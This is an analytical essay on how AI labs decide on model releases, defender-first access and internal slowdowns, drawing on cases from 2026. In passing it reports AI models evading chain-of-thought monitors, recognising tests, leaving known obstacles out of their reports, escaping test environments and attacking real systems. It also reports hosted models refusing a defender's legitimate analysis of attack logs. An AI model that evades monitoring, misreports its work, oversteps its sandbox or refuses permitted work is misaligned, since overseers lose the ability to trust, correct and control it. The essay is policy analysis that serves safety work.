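OpenAI's framework can accommodate the decision, because it counts a model's alignment (its tendency to do what its developers and users intend) as one of the safeguards. OpenAI must guard against people misusing a model like Astra and against the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. The model's abilities determine how much protection it needs. When a model exceeds its instructions, a weak one might damage a file, but Astra might break into another company's network.

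According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Once people use the model for real work, the company has to loosen that isolation and rely more on alignment. An alignment fault that is tolerable in an isolated research system can therefore be a good reason not to release the model. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

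A week or so later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it Critical in cybersecurity. It is also the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is awkward, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported on its work. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but OpenAI explained the earlier decision by comparing GPT-6.1 with what the company "wanted", and outsiders can't check a new model against that.

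Behaviour is also harder to test than capability. A model that builds a working attack during a test has shown that it can, but one that stays within its limits may have done so because it recognised the test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows, so he sees similar scores as a sign of falling behind.

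Monitoring could make up for some of this, but it has been getting harder too. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model had more control over these notes than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading them in some tests.

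These results are relevant to OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared industry thresholds. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI suggested measuring general progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Before passing the initial threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its models well enough. Judging by its last two Astra releases, OpenAI is moving away from meeting that condition.

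So a lab needs to look at a model's behaviour as well as its capability. It has good reason to stop if the model does badly on an alignment test, but a good result is only a weak reason to relax the other safeguards that the model's abilities call for.

### Vague thresholds and late tests

A vague threshold gives a lab little guidance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" that the companies didn't tie to anything measurable.

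The comparison with aviation is harsh for such a young industry. The grades also reflect what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and they predate Anthropic's version 3. But the companies could have done much better by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent.

The article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and its Critical threshold as extremely high. The vagueness mattered less with Astra than one might expect. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, even though "many" well-defended systems could mean five or fifty and the company's main published examples were one browser and one operating system. The wording would be a bigger problem with a borderline model, or with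 a lab that wanted to avoid reaching that conclusion.

A rule based on jumps would be no clearer than one based on fixed thresholds, because someone would have to decide what counts as "significantly more capable" and on which tests.

Thresholds can also leave out a danger. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking skills, and its July policy still has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The lack of one helps explain how the company could make its most prominent release decision of the year outside its own framework. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks. Even someone who thinks thresholds should decide the release could treat a large general gain as a reason to look for those risks.

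Tests can also fall behind the models. A perfect score on ExploitBench shows that the test has become too easy to measure how much further the model could go. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly hard to confidently rule out that its models had crossed its automated-research threshold, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like.

Labs can respond by assuming that a model has reached the higher danger level until they have better evidence. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model had reached it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' score on one hacking exercise had just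 risen from 27 to 76 percent in three months.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it instead promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic adopted this trigger, which is based on the size of the gain, because the threshold had become hard to judge. When tests for a specific danger fail, general capability may be the best remaining evidence.

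### Rules that labs write for themselves

A company isn't tightly bound by a rule it can change when the rule starts to cost it money. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change its framework, 11 days after saying that Astra might have crossed the framework's highest threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the framework as OpenAI's main security document.

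Some changes improve a framework, such as replacing a test known to be broken. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in response to experience, and OpenAI said its revision would bring together safeguards for training as well as deployment, which would broaden the framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and they argue that outsiders need a record of changes and reasons to distinguish such weakening from legitimate adaptation. Anthropic keeps such a record, so outsiders can trace the end of its unconditional pledge.

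A log of threshold changes only helps outsiders after the fact, though. A lab under pressure can still rewrite a threshold and release the model, and outsiders can do no more than point out the change and object. They would have even less to check if the lab decided case by case, based on how impressive each gain looked. This favours written thresholds, but only weakly unless somebody other than the lab has a say in changing them.

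### Several thresholds at once

A large jump creates a problem of its own if it takes a model past several thresholds before the lab has built safeguards for any of them.

Suppose a lab has thresholds at 60, 70 and 80 points on its scale, and its current model scores 55. The safeguards for each threshold take four months to build, and the lab has only one team that can build them. If it produces models that score 65, 75 and 85 at six-month intervals, each crosses one threshold and can be released four months later. If it goes straight to the 85-point model in month 18, it has to build all three sets of safeguards and can't release the model until month 30.

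The threshold rule handles this jump correctly even though it doesn't mention jumps. The lab waits 12 months instead of four because it has three times as much safety work to do. But it must hold back its best model for a year while competitors catch up, so its motive to reinterpret its rules is strongest when those rules matter most.

The wait also comes too late for safeguards that a lab needs during development. OpenAI requires these safeguards at its Critical level, but it didn't conclude that Astra might be at that level until it had trained and tested a version of the model. Before then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. It had to add the missing protections and pause work that didn't yet have them. Astra had moved up only one level, from High to Critical, so a larger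 jump could leave a lab much less prepared.

Stelling and colleagues recommend building a margin of safety into thresholds and specifying safeguards in advance, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A lab that sees its models improving faster can test snapshots more often during training and start earlier on the safeguards for the next level. Anthropic tried to quantify this with its fourfold trigger and sixfold buffer, but found that it couldn't predict how large a buffer it needed. A lab that can't predict this has to prepare for more than it expects. OpenAI did so in December 2025, when it prepared for every new model to reach High. Less than nine months later, Astra was at Critical.

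## The case for giving defenders access first

A danger threshold determines what safeguards a model needs, but not who should get the model first. If the model is good at breaking into computers, the order of access may matter as much as the safeguards. Attackers and defenders would both use it to find flaws in software, and differ only in whether they then exploit the flaws or fix them.

Supporters of a defender-first policy argue that a larger capability gain makes it more valuable to give defenders access first. When a lab finishes a much stronger model, nobody outside the lab can use it. Releasing it to everyone at once would help attackers and defenders at the same time, but a defender-first window, in which only defenders have access, would let them find and repair flaws that attackers with weaker models can't find yet. The larger the gain, the more of these flaws defenders can find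 during the window.

The case for giving defenders access first depends on how much the new model improves on the best model attackers can already use, which may come from another lab. If a rival has already released an equally strong model, holding the new one back gives defenders no head start, even if it is far better than the lab's previous model.

Software security already has a practice that gives defenders a head start. Someone who discovers a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, by convention after 90 days, so that the maker can repair it first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI is undermining this practice. It works only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves in the meantime, and AI makes flaws easier to find. It also works only if users can install the repair before attackers use it to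 work out what the flaw was, which now takes hours instead of days or weeks. Landolt and colleagues therefore seek to give defenders a head start at an earlier stage, when the model that finds the flaws is released.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic used this reasoning in April 2026 when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive work, though its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Early signs during training had suggested very strong general capabilities, but the company attributed the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. Biological risk doesn't seem to have driven the decision, since Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release.

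Anthropic expected the advantage to be temporary. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the partner programme, predicted that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people less committed to using them safely. A leaked Anthropic post, quoted by Platformer, warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". If that is right, a lab that withholds one model can only influence who gets these skills first, because it can't stop them from spreading.

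The announcement named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic expected the partners to search for flaws in their own and open-source code, examine programs without seeing their source code, and run penetration tests, which are practice attacks on a system to find its weak points.

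After using up Anthropic's usage credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic set no end date for the window. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but wanted to release models of that class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

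The partners worked without such blocks. Anthropic's classifiers monitored three kinds of request: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those with some innocent uses but a high potential for harm, such as developing an attack; and common requests that could still do harm, such as looking for flaws. Security teams routinely do the second and third kinds of work, so automatic blocking would have defeated the purpose of the programme. For a later general release, Anthropic planned to block requests of the first kind, and in many or most cases those of the second kind too.

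This design depends heavily on who the partners are. A repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects millions of people who never use the model, but it doesn't fix a hospital's custom-built records system. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks objects in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. He thinks defenders can match attackers' speed only when everyone can use the model on their own code.

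By then, the programme included roughly 200 organisations. Anthropic had added about 150 of them, in more than fifteen countries, in early June. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

### One model in two forms

When Anthropic announced that expansion, it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that as far as it knew, no AI developer, including itself, had developed them yet. About a week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

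These statements are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that the company first asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, then settled for less precision. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says the company tuned the safeguards conservatively, which meant they would sometimes catch harmless requests, to release the model "both safely and quickly".

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers detect risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to train another model on Fable's answers. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning skills to complete the high-risk requests. The switch to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic reported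 that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and other vetted users, with some safeguards lifted. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said this approach "emerged as the most viable" of all those the company considered (Jacobs, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*).

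In April, only vetted defenders had the model. Since June, anyone can use it, but only vetted users get its full cybersecurity skills. The defenders' advantage now lasts until attackers find a reliable way around the classifiers or get an equally good model elsewhere, rather than ending on a release date. Other users, such as accountants and web developers, can use a better model without waiting for the world's software to be made safe. Releasing the model in two forms is therefore better than simply giving defenders a period of exclusive access, provided the classifiers keep working.

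Giving some defenders access first disadvantages the rest, because their legitimate requests go to the weaker model. Anthropic has been trying to reduce this disadvantage. It released the 5.2 versions of both models on 9 November, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests and 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

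Anthropic has also opened more routes to the unrestricted version, although US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 for a time. Security teams can apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October, and Glasswing members have moved into one of those tiers. Biomedical researchers have a separate programme. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Enterprise customers who haven't passed the cybersecurity vetting can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans their code and tracks whether they fix the problems it finds. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a fund of $35 million in credits for volunteers who maintain open-source software.

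### How much a head start is worth

Landolt and colleagues try to calculate how long a defender-first window should be. They treat the release as a Stackelberg game, in which a lab moves first and a defender and an attacker respond. The lab can commit to releasing the new model to both sides at once, giving it to the defender immediately and to the attacker only after a window of a set length, or imposing an embargo that leaves both with the previous model. It picks the option that gives it the best result, given how it expects the other two to respond.

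The defender and the attacker then race over a small number of software flaws, from one to three. A round is seven days, and the game lasts 48 rounds. Each side attempts one step per round:

- The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it.
- The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a working attack. From then on it can attack in every remaining round. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can also study the patch and build an exploit from that.

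Every step except shipping can fail, and the chance of success depends on which AI model the player has.

An attack on a fully exposed flaw does one unit of damage per round. After a patch ships, its coverage grows by about 11 percentage points a round and is complete after nine rounds. The researchers based this rate on data showing that the software sector takes about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus 0.05 for each round in which the lab keeps the model from the attacker. The defender's welfare is zero at best and falls with every attack. The defender also incurs a penalty of 0.05 for each action it takes.

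Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.1, estimate them. They gave it benchmark results and the models' system cards, and had it play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The average estimates for the last two models were as follows.

| Chance of success per round | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
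| Find a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with chance *p* in each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. With Opus 4.6, an attacker needs an average of 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds, to find one flaw and exploit it. The defender's total in the comparison below is calculated the same way, with one round added for shipping.

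| Who has which model | Rounds until the attacker has an exploit | Rounds until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides upgrade to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the defender's lag grows from about one and a half rounds to three, because the defender has more steps to complete and the new model improves most at building exploits. If only the defender upgrades, it ships its patch before the attacker finishes. It still suffers some damage because users need another nine rounds to install the patch.

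The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides move from GPT-4o, the oldest of the study's five models, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changes (from -13.79 to -13.22). If the attacker is instead one generation behind, the defender's welfare rises to -9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the capability gap between the two sides, not on the level they share.

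To allow for errors in the success rates, the researchers drew new rates 150 times for each step from one model to the next and solved the game again with one flaw. Giving the defender early access was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws, depending on the step. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the figure was 95 percent, and the median window was 12 rounds, or 12 weeks. With two flaws and the average success rates, the best window was 24 rounds, or 24 weeks. That window improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release, while the penalty for the delay was 24 × 0.05 = 1.2.

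These window lengths depend on how bad delay is assumed to be, and the researchers had no data on this. They set the value at 0.05, which treats a week of withholding as a twentieth as bad as a week of attacks on one fully exposed flaw. They chose it from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor as long as possible. Having some window was still best at every value they tried, but the best window got shorter as the value rose. The researchers say they have identified a strategy, not a precise duration.

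The 80 to 95 percent range is also less certain than it looks. The spread in the draws comes from disagreement among five roles played by one language model, so it would not reflect an error that all five share.

Some of the game's simplifications are fairly harmless. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes defence look easier than it is, and the attacker cares only about damage. The result depends most on the assumption that the attacker can't get the new model, or anything as good, until the window closes. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. They also include only one defender, who always has access, so the game leaves out defenders still waiting for access, such as hospitals.

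More surprisingly, the benefit of early access in the game isn't limited to large jumps. For the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini, early access was best in 87 percent of draws, with a median window of 25 rounds, twice as long as for Mythos Preview. Every step takes longer with weak models, so the head start has to last longer too. In a separate test with invented values, a larger gain over the previous model did lengthen the best window. But a lab that followed the game's results literally would hold back almost every release for months, so it would still need a danger threshold to decide which models justify a delay.

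The work also suggests that defenders need more help with testing and writing patches than with finding flaws, since the chances of doing these had the most influence on the defender's welfare. Security practitioners seem to have a similar worry. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP expect attackers to overwhelm organisations in the near term by using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. A lab could make an early-access window more useful, without lengthening it, by helping its partners test patches.

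### Whose access a lab delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops the assumption that attackers must wait for the lab to release a model. A state agency or a large criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a comparable foreign model. A volunteer who maintains open-source software often has none of these options. Withholding a model may therefore delay defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to delay.

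In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take a little over a year on average to find an adequate substitute for the restricted model, and ordinary defenders take 1.4 years. After one year of restriction, 61 percent of the attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of the defenders. That gap alone doesn't justify releasing the model, because opportunists, who would attack only if a suitable tool were easy to get, have hardly any substitutes and would gain almost the whole capability from a release.

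A defender-first window works, on this account, only if the chosen defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the window in years, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. A rate of 2.5 per year means an average wait of 1/2.5 years, or just under five months. That is Commey's baseline for defenders, and the baseline for attackers is 0.95. With these rates, the 12-week window from *The Oracle's Gambit* would succeed 40 percent of the time and the 24-week window 58 percent. Even an endless window would succeed only 72 percent of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

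If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and extending it barely helps. Commey therefore wants labs to tie the window to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems, repaired open-source components and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise ship a fix. New foreign weights of similar quality would be a reason to review the decision. Anthropic's announcement of Glasswing included no such conditions. It tied a wider release to progress on the company's own safeguards and set no target for repairs.

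Commey cites the only measurement that approximates how quickly attackers could catch up. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests the lag was six to ten months. Commey cautions that this lag is not the time a particular attacker needs. But if it held for Mythos Preview, a 24-week window would end at about the time anyone could download a similar model. Commey's calculation also leaves out leaks from the chosen partners. According to a headline on the technology site VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly got access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

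A lab's restrictions can also block defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried frontier models from unnamed commercial providers, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, but with a vetted fallback for work they reject. A lab that admits defenders by application should therefore admit them before an emergency, since a company under attack can't wait for approval.

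Commey compares four policies, including a defender-first window that ends when the weights are published. With the baseline values, a window of 1.72 years did slightly better than releasing open weights with safeguards immediately. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the window was best in 31 percent and the immediate safeguarded release in 44 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions. They also apply only loosely to Anthropic, which has kept Fable and Mythos on servers where it can still change the safeguards.

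### Biology and persuasion

A software patch removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. Few other fields have anything like it.

When a model helps someone produce a known virus, there is no fault for defenders to repair. Vaccines and drugs are a defence, but people have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute them, and a vaccine against one virus may not work against another. If a countermeasure takes five years on average and attackers find a substitute model as quickly as in Commey's baseline, Commey's formula gives even an endless window only a 17 percent chance of success.

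Anthropic has treated cybersecurity and biology differently from the start. It let Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for cybersecurity without blocking their requests, but kept its safeguards against biological weapons and controlled who could get an exemption. In June it planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, according to VKTR.

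A vetted-access programme for biology looks like Glasswing but has a different justification. A vetted biologist may use the model to find a new drug, which is a good reason to give her access. But her work doesn't make it much safer to give everyone else the same access a few months later. Vetted access can be a stage on the way to a wider release in cybersecurity, but in biology it may have to be permanent, or last until the safeguards are good enough without it.

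When deciding whether to give defenders access first, a lab should consider whether the particular attack can be fixed, rather than which field it belongs to. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. With early access to a model that finds sequences their software misses, they could fix the software before attackers exploit the gap. Anthropic tests its models for this skill, and Mythos Preview did worse at it than Opus 4.6. If a later model does much better, these companies should get it early.

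The closest thing to a fix for machine-written persuasion is a detector that recognises machine-written text, but OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 was less accurate than the company thought real use would require. Early access might help a newspaper or a social network learn what a new model's propaganda looks like, but readers would still have to become harder to fool, which a software update can't achieve.

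## The case for slowing work inside the lab as well

When a lab holds a new model back from the public, its own staff usually keep using it. They give it access to the company's code and computers, and much of its work is AI research. Some people therefore think a lab should respond to a large jump in capability by slowing training and internal use instead of, or at least in addition to, delaying public release, because some of the danger begins as soon as the model exists.

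### What can go wrong before release

METR made this argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Even before a lab runs its pre-launch tests, someone could steal a model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, followed in April 2025 with *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report focused on labs that use models to automate their own research. If that research speeds up out of public view, staff may lose track of what the models are doing. Even if they keep control, the company could become very powerful before any government notices.

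Limiting public release does little to reduce the risks a model poses inside the lab. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the classifiers on the lab's servers, and a model too dangerous to release is a more attractive target. A model that helps build its successor can also pass on its faults. For example, if it has learned to hide mistakes in code, some of those mistakes may end up in the software that trains the next model.

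Outsiders have begun to examine these risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger from misaligned agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rules on internal deployment have developed more slowly. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's framework for complying with a California law has no binding provisions on it. That framework is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

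### OpenAI's pauses from July to September 2026

OpenAI slowed its internal work several times in three months. As background, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer in which several companies' models got out of closed test environments and sometimes broke into real systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* covers the August pauses, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the September pause.

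| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or limited | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The agents it held responsible for an attack, which it moved to contain | It found that they had probably attacked another company during a test |
| 7 August | Internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | It couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level |
| 18 August (announced) | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models meant for release; its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August | It was strengthening its safeguards after the July attack |
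| By 25 September | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | On 20 September an agent in training had got around an internet filter |

The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted the large training run, and about three weeks later it stopped work inside the company again. So a model can be ready for customers, with classifiers and account limits in place, while the lab still can't safely train the next one. OpenAI also made most of these pauses after something had gone wrong, and waiting for an incident is a poor policy if the first serious one could do great harm.

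### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei wants labs to slow down earlier. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and gave two reasons for his increased concern, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*: AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks beyond their assigned task. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment research. He proposed evaluators embedded in each lab, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China.

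His second essay, of 30 November, moves from the general idea to particular delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a halt to AI development. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. But he wants the industry to slow down, and he describes what Anthropic has already done:

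- It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training) from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.
- It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring.
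- For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

The six-week delay applies only to pretraining, and the pause in general release has no fixed end. Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the training delay, and that Anthropic is using the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of these may have been trivial, but the staff transfers are a substantial sacrifice for a company competing with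 other labs.

Amodei's larger aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. He thinks today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. He wants the US Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait, and Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

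Amodei also considers broader ways to slow the frontier. As Johnson reports, a law could limit the computing power that labs spend on AI research, or it could block them from training and deploying new models until they have matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach because it rewards a lab for building better safeguards by letting it move sooner, which a cap on computing power does not.

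### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress

Amodei's proposed wait matters most if AI is already speeding up AI research. The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

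METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

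The result depends on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration may not be real.

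METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). METR learned that most of AI's contribution came from assisting researchers rather than from working alone.

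Staff estimated a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If models are improving only twice as fast, either people overestimate how much AI helps them or much of their extra output does little to improve the models. Their estimates are therefore weak evidence of how fast the models are improving.

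METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. It also can't share much of its reasoning publicly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement about one company.

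Constantin reports that, weeks before Amodei's second essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Crossing the threshold doesn't mean disaster is close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though it said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

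But Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on this threshold. They apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if every rival with a similar model has shown that it can contain the risk. Amodei himself writes that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the first condition probably doesn't hold, and there is little sign that the second does. So Anthropic's delays look voluntary, and it could end them without breaking its policy.

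### What a waiting period does to the pace

Suppose a lab can't start on its next model until it is allowed to use the latest one for research. If development takes D days and the wait lasts W days, the lab produces 365 ÷ (D + W) models a year.

| Development time per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 45 days | 8.1 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
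| 15 days | 24.3 | 12.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

A fixed wait between model generations slows a lab proportionally more as its research gets faster. A 14-day wait hardly matters to a lab that needs six months per generation, but it almost halves the output of one that needs 15 days. With a 90-day wait, a lab can't exceed about four generations a year, however fast its research becomes.

Anthropic may be closest to the middle row. According to The Indian Express, it finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. But each may be a smaller step than a full generation.

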